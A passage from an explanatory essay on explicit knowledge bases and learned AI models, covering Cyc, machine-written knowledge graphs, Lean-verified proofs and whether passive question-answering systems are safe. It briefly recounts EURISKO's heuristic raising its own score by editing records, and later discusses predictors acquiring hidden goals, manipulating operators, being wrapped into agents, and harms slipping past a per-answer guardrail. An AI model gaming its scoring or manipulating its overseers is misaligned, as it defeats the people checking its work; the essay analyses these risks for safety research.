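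A high score on these tests is also a poor predictor of what else a model can do. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four popular common-sense tests, including WinoGrande, a roughly 44,000-sentence successor to the Winograd challenge. They then gave the same models eight other tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request.

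The common-sense tests predicted performance well on only two of the eight tasks, one about people with false beliefs and the other about following physical changes through a short story. When the researchers ranked the 23 models by a task instead of by a common-sense test, a model moved six places on average. The ranking on WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking on the false-belief task, but this was 0.35 when the WinoGrande sentences were paraphrased.

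Gevers and Daelemans also checked whether general ability explained the results. None of the links was statistically significant after they controlled for a model's size, family and scores in grammar, science and mathematics, although 23 models are too few to rule out a real effect.

All 23 were openly available models with at most 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), from families such as Llama 3 and OPT. They were well behind the leading models of 2026. The study is good evidence against relying on the tests, but it does not show that the best models lack common sense. Those models' performance on long, practical tasks is more informative and matters more for judging danger.

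### A knowledge graph written by a language model

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) tried reversing Lenat's order. They had a model that had already learned from text write down common sense, then compared the result with ATOMIC, a knowledge graph that paid workers had written by hand. ATOMIC links everyday events to their likely causes and effects. For example, if X starts running, one effect is that X gets in shape.

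The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers picked 100 good events from ATOMIC and showed ten at a time to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. It continued the list until they had 165,000 different events. The hand-written graph had 6,200.
2. For each event, GPT-3 completed sentences about seven relations, including what X wanted, what X needed beforehand and what might get in the way. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 6.46 million triples.
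3. People judged 10,000 of these triples, and the researchers used the judgments to train a smaller model, the critic, to throw out bad ones.

Crowd workers then rated samples from each graph. Three people judged each triple, and the majority decided.

| Knowledge graph | Triples | Share that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| Written by GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
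| Written by GPT-3, light filtering | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| Written by GPT-3, strict filtering | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

With strict filtering, the machine-written graph was four times as large as the human one and more accurate. The rejected triples included one in which X can't find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt. The estimated cost was about $6,000 for generating the triples, compared with at least $40,000 for the human graph. A small model trained on the strictly filtered triples then drew conclusions about new events. Raters accepted 87.5% of them, compared with 73.3% for GPT-3 itself and 81.5% for a similar small model trained on the human graph.

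People still wrote the example events, the prompts and the text GPT-3 had learned from, and they made the judgments used to train the critic. The experiment also covered only seven of ATOMIC's 23 relations and left physical and temporal common sense for later work.

The triples cost about a tenth of a cent each, far less than Cyc's assertions, but they were much less precise. They consist of short English phrases, and an inference engine that matches symbols would not match "gets in shape" with "becomes fit", even though they mean the same thing. Cyc's staff dealt with this problem by choosing a separate symbol for each meaning. GPT-3 removed much of the labour of writing down common sense, but not the labour of making it precise enough for long chains of deduction.

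### Did anyone import Cyc?

In a 2008 post, Hanson predicted that serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge. He also expected programs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. One commenter asked whether an AI might instead skip curated databases and use Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is much closer to what happened.

There is no public evidence that a leading developer has trained a model on Cyc, but developers disclose too little to rule it out. The only dataset OpenAI names for GPT-5.2 is Common Crawl, a huge collection of copied web pages, though it also mentions "reference materials" and private datasets. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl too, along with specialised datasets from platforms such as GitHub. Either description could cover Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers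 edit, and Common Crawl may contain some of its pages.

EU law requires these summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 of them, plus 46 models that should have one but apparently don't. It gives the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The lab also noticed that the summaries leave out every data source currently involved in a lawsuit over AI training, so a source may have been important even if it isn't listed. Disclosures under a Californian law are no more specific. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had identified particular datasets in theirs.

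In 2023 Lenat was still presenting the combination of Cyc with language models as a proposal. He would probably have known if a large developer had licensed his knowledge base, so this is some indirect evidence that none had. Even if one had, Cyc would have made up very little of the training data. If each of its 30 million assertions took 20 tokens, they would come to 600 million tokens, or 0.006% of a training set of 10 trillion. Cyc might still have been useful, since a small amount of unusually good data can help, as the filtered triples did.

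Hanson's prediction therefore remains unconfirmed, and developers did not need Cyc in the way he expected. Lenat was right that a capable AI has to know a great deal, but it could learn this from data without people first entering the knowledge by hand.

### Human knowledge without the labels

Language models fit "The Bitter Lesson" less neatly than their supporters often assume. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton agreed that the models use massive computation but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen.

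Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, and cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a program can work out mathematical consequences by computation but has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. Both agree that today's models depend on an enormous amount of human writing.

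Developers still consult experts. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create training data that represents real knowledge work. MYCIN's builders also consulted specialists, but they needed rules from them. A model can learn from examples of the work itself, so an expert can pass on a skill without being able to put it into words. This avoids part of the difficulty that Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers described.

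A model trained this way contains human knowledge implicitly. Cyc has an assertion that nobody eats while asleep. A language model's training data may not include that sentence, but it includes many stories in which people wake up and then have breakfast. Both systems can infer that a sleeping man isn't eating, but in the language model this knowledge is spread across parameters that are also used for other things.

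The claim depends heavily on the word "explicitly". Without it, the claim would be that modelling human knowledge does not produce dangerously capable AI, and language models are strong evidence against that. In June 2026, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 led tests of coding, cybersecurity and scientific research. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and it released Fable 5 to the public with added classifiers that screen for dangerous uses.

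The success of these models supports the view that writing knowledge by hand was not the route to capable AI, but it doesn't prove that explicit knowledge could never lead to it. Sutton told Patel that his lesson was an observation about one period of 70 years and need not hold for the next 70. His economic argument depends on people writing the knowledge, and GPT-3's knowledge graph shows that a computer can now do much of that work. More computation can therefore produce more explicit knowledge, although searching it and deciding what is relevant are still problems.

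Whether the claim applies to a particular project depends on how the project uses the knowledge people have written down. It applies if a hospital's ontology only feeds an inference engine that checks prescriptions. If the hospital also uses the ontology and its doctors' notes to train a model, being able to read the ontology is no evidence that the model's abilities will stay narrow.

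## Does explicit knowledge make learned systems more capable?

Lenat thought Cyc could help language models even though they had learned to read without it. If he was right, the fourth part of the claim, that explicit knowledge doesn't make other systems much more capable, would be false. In a few fields, researchers have come close to comparing the same learned model with and without explicit knowledge, and the results depend heavily on what the system uses the knowledge for.

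### What Lenat and Marcus proposed

Lenat and Marcus start from the two systems' different strengths. A language model can discuss almost anything, fluently and at once, but it sometimes makes things up. Cyc covers less and understands English less well, but it can give the source of every fact and rule behind an answer. In a hybrid, the learned model would therefore supply breadth and the knowledge base would supply reliability. They suggest five ways to combine them:

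- Cyc could catch a language model's false statements, and each system could be made to argue against the other.
- Cyc could write training text, in the form of millions or billions of statements too obvious for people to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe.
- A language model could draft new entries for Cyc. GPT-3 tried to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked nearly right, except that the *date* was doing the touching. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might still find it easier to repair such a draft than to start from English.
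- Cyc could take the latest statements in a conversation, work out what follows from them, and pass the conclusions back to the model.
- Cyc could explain patterns that a statistical program had found. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it looked for chains of causes that might connect a mutation to a disease. One chain ended in weak bones and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patient records.

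The last of these had already been tried in a real project, but with database statistics rather than a language model. The others were proposals, and the paper does not report how a model performs with and without Cyc.

Marcus later argued in a July 2025 essay, "How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI", that the industry had come to agree with him. He pointed out that leading models now use a Python interpreter, a program that carries out code exactly. xAI's Grok 4 scored about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and about 39% when it could run Python and search the web. The gain is large, but these figures don't show how much of it came from web search. A Python interpreter also contains the rules of a programming language but no facts about medicine or history. Marcus's examples are therefore good evidence for hybrid systems but weak evidence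 for stores of knowledge like Cyc.

### AlphaGeometry with and without its language model

The best-known comparison comes from AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. It solves geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Its inference engine uses hand-written rules of geometry and some algebra for angles and ratios. Like the engine in Ada's case, it derives everything it can from the given facts and then stops.

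The engine can't add a new point to the figure, and many proofs need one. Suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and we want to show that the angles at B and C are equal too. A textbook might add D, the midpoint of BC, and draw a line from A to D. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so their angles match. *AI for Mathematics* (2026), a survey, describes how AlphaGeometry gets such points:

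1. The engine derives everything that follows from the figure.
2. If the goal isn't among the results, the language model suggests an extra point, such as D.
3. The engine starts again with the larger figure, and the cycle repeats until it reaches the goal or runs out of time.

Trinh's team tried different combinations on 30 olympiad problems.

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
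| Engine with geometry rules only | 7 |
| Engine with algebra as well | 14 |
| Full engine, with extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, with extra points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| Full engine, with extra points from AlphaGeometry's own language model | 25 |

*Newclid* (2024), a paper on a replacement for AlphaGeometry, gives the same totals of 14 and 25. The trained model therefore added 11 problems to the 14 that the full engine could solve, and the hand-written heuristics added four. But to tell whether explicit knowledge makes a *learned* model more capable, we need to measure what the engine adds to the model. GPT-4 solved no problems alone and 15 with the engine, although the engine could solve 14 by itself.

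The rules also helped train AlphaGeometry's language model. The team generated random figures, used the engine to deduce facts about each one, and traced which points each proof used. Some proofs needed a point that the theorem did not mention, and the model could learn from these when adding a point is useful. The team produced about 100 million theorems and proofs this way without using any human proofs, so the model learned geometry from data generated by explicit rules.

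Stronger symbolic methods soon narrowed the gap. In 2024 Shiven Sinha and colleagues combined the engine with Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s, and solved 21 of the problems on a laptop without a language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that even adding points at random solved 25. Its proposed method, HAGeo, picks points using hand-written heuristics and solved 28. HAGeo uses no neural network, but its engine is about twenty times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, so it can try many more points.

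On these 30 problems, a better engine and better heuristics could replace the language model. Some evidence suggests the model could also replace the engine. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the language models in AlphaGeometry's successor were quite good at writing full proofs by themselves. The successor solved 84% of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. The team upgraded both the language model and the engine, so we can't tell from the 84% which improved more.

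Olympiad geometry has a small vocabulary and is a closed world in the sense that MYCIN's builders used the term. HAGeo, an explicit system, performs at the level of a gold medallist in olympiad geometry but can't do anything else.

### Practising against a proof checker

Most of mathematics is much less tidy. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, works in Lean, a language in which people write theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. Here is a very short example:

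```
theorem square_even (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * n) :=
  h.mul_right n
```

The first line states that if a whole number *n* is even, then *n* × *n* is even too. The second line proves this by citing a theorem from mathlib, Lean's shared library, that an even number times any number is even. If someone changes the conclusion to `Odd (n * n)`, Lean rejects the proof, even if a persuasive explanation comes with it.

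Mathlib is explicit knowledge modelling on a very large scale. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Cyc is larger, but mathematicians agree on exactly what terms such as "even" mean, and Lean can check each new theorem before it goes into mathlib. No program could do the same for the commonsense claims that Lenat's staff wrote for Cyc, such as that people love their children.

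The library proves nothing new by itself. Lean has procedures for filling in routine steps, but a person or another program has to decide what to prove and find the main argument. A learned model can do this, and the library and the checker give it somewhere to practise. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe how AlphaProof learned:

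1. The team trained a language model on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from the human-written proofs in mathlib. These showed it what a sensible next step looks like.
2. Another model translated ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Nature Asia (2025) puts the total at 80 million statements.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. It proposed a step, and Lean either rejected the step or returned what was left to prove.
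4. Whenever Lean accepted a whole proof, the training made AlphaProof more likely to take similar steps in future, so it could move on to harder statements.

Nobody could mark attempts at 80 million problems by hand, and a language model marking them would make mistakes that AlphaProof might learn to exploit. AlphaProof can't edit the results of Lean's proof checks, unlike EURISKO's heuristic H59, which raised its own score by editing the records. Even a badly translated problem is useful for practice, because it is still a precise statement and Lean can check any attempted proof of it.

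Google DeepMind (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

Mathlib's contribution is harder to separate from Lean's. One hint comes from a later Google DeepMind agent, in which a language model proposes strategies and Lean verifies each step. The Brief (2026) reports that the agent solved nine of the 353 open problems it attempted from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and proved 44 of the 492 conjectures it attempted about number sequences, for hundreds of dollars per problem. Most of its successes were in areas that mathlib already covers in depth, which fits the idea that a bigger library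 makes the agent more capable. But people tend to formalise the best-understood areas first, and problems there may be easier.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's result, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points at the olympiad, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, without using Lean and within the contestants' time limits. Sutton's argument about general methods would lead us to expect this result, which is the best evidence that a learned model can reason well about mathematics without a formal library.

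Formal mathematics may still have played a part in training these systems. Google said that it had trained Deep Think with theorem-proving data, among other things, and neither company published enough detail to settle the question. AlphaGeometry's language model learned from an engine's proofs and could then write some proofs without the engine. If these systems learned from formal proofs in the same way, a test that removes the explicit knowledge only from the finished system would miss most of that knowledge's effect.

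### How the proofs of 2026 were found

*(Finding a proof and checking it are separate jobs, and Lean's part in each varies.)*

| Result | Who or what found it | What Lean did |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Erdős problems (May) | A Google DeepMind agent | Checked each step during the search |
| Blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations (September) | 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model | Checked a formal version of the result |
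| 372 results in many fields (October) | An internal OpenAI model, mostly from a single prompt | Fully checked 42% of them |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | A mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude | Checked the only published version |

The October results are the clearest case of discovery without a finished formal proof. OpenAI announced them on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one agent, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, but only 42% had a complete Lean certificate, so the model must have found many of its solutions without one.

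Lean would have been useful for the rest. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and his colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. But Lean only checks a proof against the formal statement, which may differ from the problem its author had in mind. At that stage, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

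The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and "blow-up" is when a smooth flow breaks down in a finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents found such a case and that Lean has checked the result. Hales describes the Lean version as a translation made by AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises an objection by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If they are right, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check is not evidence that the written proof is correct.

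Mathematicians now treat the formal check as part of the work. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on related equations with Anthropic's models. According to Scientific American, they proved in August that the simpler Euler equations blow up, and verified the proof in Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) adds that they published three results in September but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. Lean affected what they were willing to publish, which made their work more reliable, whether or not Lean helped them find the argument.

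### The Riemann hypothesis

Lean mattered most for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times as long as mathlib, and has no accompanying readable paper. Torres notes that written versions had been more than 250,000 pages long.

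Alpöge's account is mostly about mathematical ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the search. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* adds that the result seems to have needed his expertise, unlike other recent AI proofs. Specialists could not understand his outline, and one told the magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

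A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof. Their work shows what an existing library contributes to a check like this:

- Experts had already put the statement of the hypothesis into mathlib and vetted it, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's version.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was the same as mathlib's statement.
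- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, two of which come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.
- The proof depends directly on nothing except mathlib.

For now, no human reader could replace this check. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks three of that day's results by how well people have digested them and puts this one last. By contrast, specialists had managed to unpack OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

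Lean probably also helped Claude find the proof. An argument of 250,000 pages is too long to keep correct by rereading, but a model that can have each piece checked can safely build on the pieces that pass. This is an inference from the proof's size, as there is no public comparison with an attempt without Lean. In August, Claude had improved an earlier result about the same function, raising a bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic says two of its mathematicians studied and validated the paper on that result, which also has a formal proof, so shorter arguments can still be checked by reading.

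Language models can check ordinary proofs too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that about eight hours later, readers using several AI models had found problems in it. A model's objections are not guaranteed to be correct, but this check was fast and needed no formal library.

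### Language models now write the library

People who wrote formal proofs by hand faced the same bottleneck as Cyc's staff. Hales, who led the proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, says that its formal version took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. At the Kepler project's pace, people would have needed about 520 work-years to write that many lines. Machine-written proofs are wordier, though. Pruning cut one of them from 500,000 lines to 200,000, and if the Fermat proof could also be cut by 60%, the estimate would still be about 200 work-years.

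In mathematics, learned models have removed much of the labour of writing knowledge down, and Lean checks that new entries in the library follow from the old ones. A larger library gives the next model more theorems to cite and more proofs to learn from, so models and libraries could keep improving each other. The strength of this effect is unknown because nobody has measured how much better a model gets when its library doubles in size.

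### Medical exercises from a knowledge graph

Medicine has large knowledge graphs, though it has no equivalent of Lean. In 2025 Bhishma Dedhia, Yuval Kansal and Niraj Jha used one to train a language model, turning each path they followed through the graph into a question. For example, a path might link a symptom to a disease and the disease to a drug, which gives a question about how to treat a patient with that symptom. They produced 24,000 questions with worked reasoning and used them to train QwQ-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters.

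The trained model beat leading reasoning models on ICD-Bench, a test the team built to cover 15 areas of medicine, and its lead was widest on the hardest questions. The test favoured the model because its questions came from the same kind of graph path as the training exercises. The model also beat the original QwQ-32B on medical tests written by other people, which is more convincing evidence. But we can't separate the value of the graph from the value of extra training without a fair comparison, such as a second copy of the model trained on 24,000 good textbook questions.

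Kansal and Jha followed this up in January 2026, this time also using the graph to help mark the answers. They rewarded a model with 14 billion parameters for reasoning through the right links as well as for reaching the right conclusion. The model trained on questions that took one to three links to answer, then outperformed much larger models on questions that took four or five. This suggests that it had learned to combine medical facts, since it can't have memorised paths of a length it had never seen.

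The graph is a less reliable check on the model's answers than Lean. If the graph contains a mistake, such as one of the many false penicillin allergies in patients' records, training rewards the model for repeating it.

### Looking facts up

The most obvious use of a knowledge base is to let a language model consult it, but results here are less impressive. In 2021 Mrigank Raman and colleagues took models that answered commonsense questions with the help of a knowledge graph, and altered the graph until its facts meant something quite different. The models did about as well as before, so any benefit from the graph didn't come mainly from its facts being true.

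Those models were small by today's standards. In a more recent method, GraphRAG, a program builds a graph from a collection of documents, and a language model then consults the graph. Zhishang Xiang and colleagues noted in 2025 that GraphRAG often did worse than an ordinary text search on real tasks. In their own tests, a graph gave little or no advantage on simple factual questions but helped with questions that required combining several facts.

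A capable model can already supply many common facts, and a search engine can find most of the others. But a hospital's record that Ada is allergic to beta-lactams is in no training set, and the model can't infer the allergy. Access to private or very recent facts can make a model's answers much more useful, but the same facts in a plain document might do just as well.

### A shared record for a research agent

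Kosmos, a research agent that Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, uses explicit knowledge as a shared memory. Given a dataset and a goal, it runs for up to 12 hours. Some of its agents analyse the data while others read the literature, and they record what they have found and what to try next in what the company calls a structured world model. This shared record is meant to keep them from losing track of their purpose, as agents usually do on long tasks.

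In an average run, agents read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code over about 200 sessions. Scientists who worked with the company estimated that a 20-cycle run did work that would have taken them about six months. They also found that the number of valuable findings rose in proportion to the number of cycles, which is some evidence that the agents kept working toward their goal.

Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports to be accurate, including about 86% of those based on data analysis but only 58% of those that interpreted the results. So a shared record did not make the agents' reasoning reliable, even though every statement cited code or a paper.

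These figures are for the whole system. Measuring the world model's effect would require running Kosmos without it, and then with a plain text file in its place. Coding agents already keep notes in ordinary files for the same purpose, so the benefit may come from having a lasting record of any kind.

### Which uses increase capability?

The evidence that explicit knowledge makes learned systems more capable is strongest when the knowledge is used as a training signal. AlphaGeometry's model learned from an engine's proofs, AlphaProof learned from Lean's proof checks, and the medical models improved after training on a graph. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the knowledge perfectly, but all of them suggest that it helped. This use is also the easiest to overlook, because the finished model may no longer contain or draw on the knowledge that helped to train it.

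When explicit knowledge is used to check results, it clearly affects which ones people can trust, and the Riemann proof is an extreme case. Its effect on discovery is harder to measure. Explicit knowledge was built into the search for solutions to the Erdős problems, but OpenAI's model found many of its October results without a complete formal proof. A reference store helps little with common facts and more with questions that combine several facts. The effect of a shared memory like Kosmos's has not been measured separately.

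The fourth part of the claim is therefore false as a general statement. Explicit knowledge has made some learned systems more capable, although the learned model supplied most of the general ability in each case. Lenat and Marcus were right that explicit knowledge and learned models could help each other, but the largest gains came from exact rules and proofs in mathematics, not from common sense.

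Whether any of this brings dangerous capability closer depends on how far mathematical skill carries over to other tasks. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes Yudkowsky, who called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right, but the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

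For a particular project, whether a model can use the knowledge to practise matters more than how much knowledge there is. A hospital that publishes a list of 10,000 drugs gives a model some facts to look up. If it also publishes an accurate simulator that scores every proposed treatment, a model can try millions of treatments and learn from the results. A model could learn the same way from a simulator for something harmful, even if people had written every rule by hand.

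## Is a system that only answers questions safe?

A knowledge base acts only when someone asks it a question, and it stops once it has answered. Hanson had this in mind when he wrote that a program that can only draw conclusions and ask questions is unlikely to be very dangerous. If he was right, even a far more capable successor to Cyc would be safe as long as it stayed passive, however much it knew.

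### The argument from passivity

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. To cause a catastrophe through its own actions, a system needs goals and some means of acting on them.
2. A system that only stores facts, draws inferences and answers questions has no goals.
3. It has no means of acting either, because people decide what to do with its answers.

If these are true, such a system can't cause a catastrophe through its own actions. Users could still do harm with its answers, so this doesn't show that the system is safe.

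In Ada's case, the knowledge is the two facts and the rule, and the engine searches them for conclusions. The nurse has the goal, which is to treat Ada without harming her. Only the nurse has the means to act, unless the hospital lets the system cancel prescriptions. The argument from passivity relies on the system having no goals or means to act, but it places no limit on the system's knowledge or search.

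Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a similar line between "tools" and "agents" in the early 2010s. The writer Gwern quotes his definitions in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. They come down to this:

```
Tool    1. Work out which action would best achieve P.
        2. Show the user that action and the reasons for it.

Agent   1. Work out which action would best achieve P.
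        2. Carry out that action.
```

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Tricking the driver would serve no purpose, and he thought a very capable AI could work the same way. But a tool and an agent find the best option in the same way, and that step contains nearly all the difficult work. Anyone who has the tool can turn it into an agent by making it carry out the best option instead of displaying it.

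### Scientist AI

The most developed plan for a powerful but passive system is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio's group proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They argue that people can lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to act, so removing any one of these prevents most such risks. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and limits the AI's actions to giving probabilities.

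It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is. A theory $T$ gets more weight if it is short and if it fits the data $D$ well. The probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is then an average over all the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose two theories explain a drug trial equally well, and one implies a 2% risk of serious harm and the other 40%. The system should report the average, 21%. A system that used only one theory might report 2% with just as much confidence.

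The design also distinguishes "someone wrote that X" from "X is true". A language model learns to continue text as a person would, and people have goals and sometimes lie. Scientist AI would treat each sentence as evidence to explain, and the author's intentions could be part of the explanation.

People could read Scientist AI's theories, which are written in ordinary or formal language. But its inference machine is a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues expect that many of its quick answers won't be fully interpretable. Scientist AI would therefore be a hybrid system. Readable knowledge doesn't prevent a system from having goals, so Scientist AI's passivity would come from how developers train and use it.

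Even a system that only answers questions has a means of acting, because its answers can affect the world. Suppose a bank's customers will withdraw their money if a trusted forecast says the bank will fail. Whether the system predicts failure or survival, its published forecast will come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one it should give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has a single answer, but the answer is less useful to anyone who does see it.

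They also concede the main objection, which is that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answers and reports back what happened. A user could also ask it how to make a weapon. They propose having a second copy of the system estimate the risk of each question and answer and block those above a threshold, but they add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

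### LawZero's safety case

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose design principle is that understanding "can be disentangled from preference". LawZero's main theoretical result of 2026 is an argument that training is unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals.

The argument depends on a condition called consequence-invariance (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). Training must never favour one version of the predictor over another because of the effects of its answers. For example, if a developer published forecasts from ten versions of an election predictor and kept the version whose forecasts came true most often, that could select for forecasts that come true because they sway voters. To meet the condition, developers have to choose between versions using a fixed set of past data. The predictor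 can still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including harmful ones.

The central theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

We group randomly initialised predictors by how inaccurate they are. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

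Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because a serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens a chatbot's replies for harm to users' mental health. Gradual harm to 100 people might require it to misjudge 100 replies to each person, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10000} = 10^{-20000}$.

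They call this number illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors are usually correlated, so a predictor that misses slow manipulation in one conversation will probably miss it in the next, and the true share could be much larger. Nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ in practice. The paper specifies what the data-preparation software must do, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm and leaves testing to future work.

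The theorem covers a predictor with a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount. An answer that raised the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would add about 2.3 to the log-odds. But small increases can add up when a user, such as a planning program, asks for many small steps. If each of 100 answers added 0.05, and the effects simply accumulated, the risk would go from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 70, though every answer might have passed the check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a real deployment needs a limit on the total increase.

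The proof therefore supports the premise that a passive system can lack goals, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. It does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero is now researching such "agentic extensions", according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Later in July, LawZero announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

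### A powerful world model without an agent

In *Research Agenda* (2025), the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes a plan closer to Cyc's. He wants a world model in a symbolic language that people can read, organised so that they can navigate it like a large codebase. It should be powerful enough to yield instructions for enhancing adult intelligence or making advanced AI safe.

Ruthenis proposes building this model automatically instead of having people write it. He thinks symbolic methods failed because they are a poor way to *learn*, even if the best finished description of the world is symbolic. His process would compress a large, varied body of data into the shortest description it can find in a readable language such as Python. A good compressor avoids repetition, so it should discover general concepts by itself. For example, defining "cell" once takes less space than describing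 every cell from scratch. Ruthenis optimistically expects the work to take three to five years, but he had only preliminary ideas for one of its three main problems, how to divide raw data into comparable examples.

He acknowledges that a useful world model would have to be the result of very strong optimisation, and writes that "strongly optimized things are inherently dangerous, agent-like or not". The failures he wants to rule out include a model that contains simulated superintelligent agents, and one whose output manipulates its operators into building such an agent. He also concedes that the process that produces the model must be powerful, and that it must not develop goals of its own. He is cautiously optimistic about both the model and the process, but he hasn't settled how the process would work, so nobody can yet check whether it would be safe.

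One reader argued in the comments that a good world model can't come from a process that doesn't care about anything. The reader's reason was that there are endless facts to learn, such as how shirts wrinkle, and only wanting something makes one fact worth more than another. Ruthenis replied that people could direct the process by choosing its data, and could combine the model's concepts themselves when they needed an invention.

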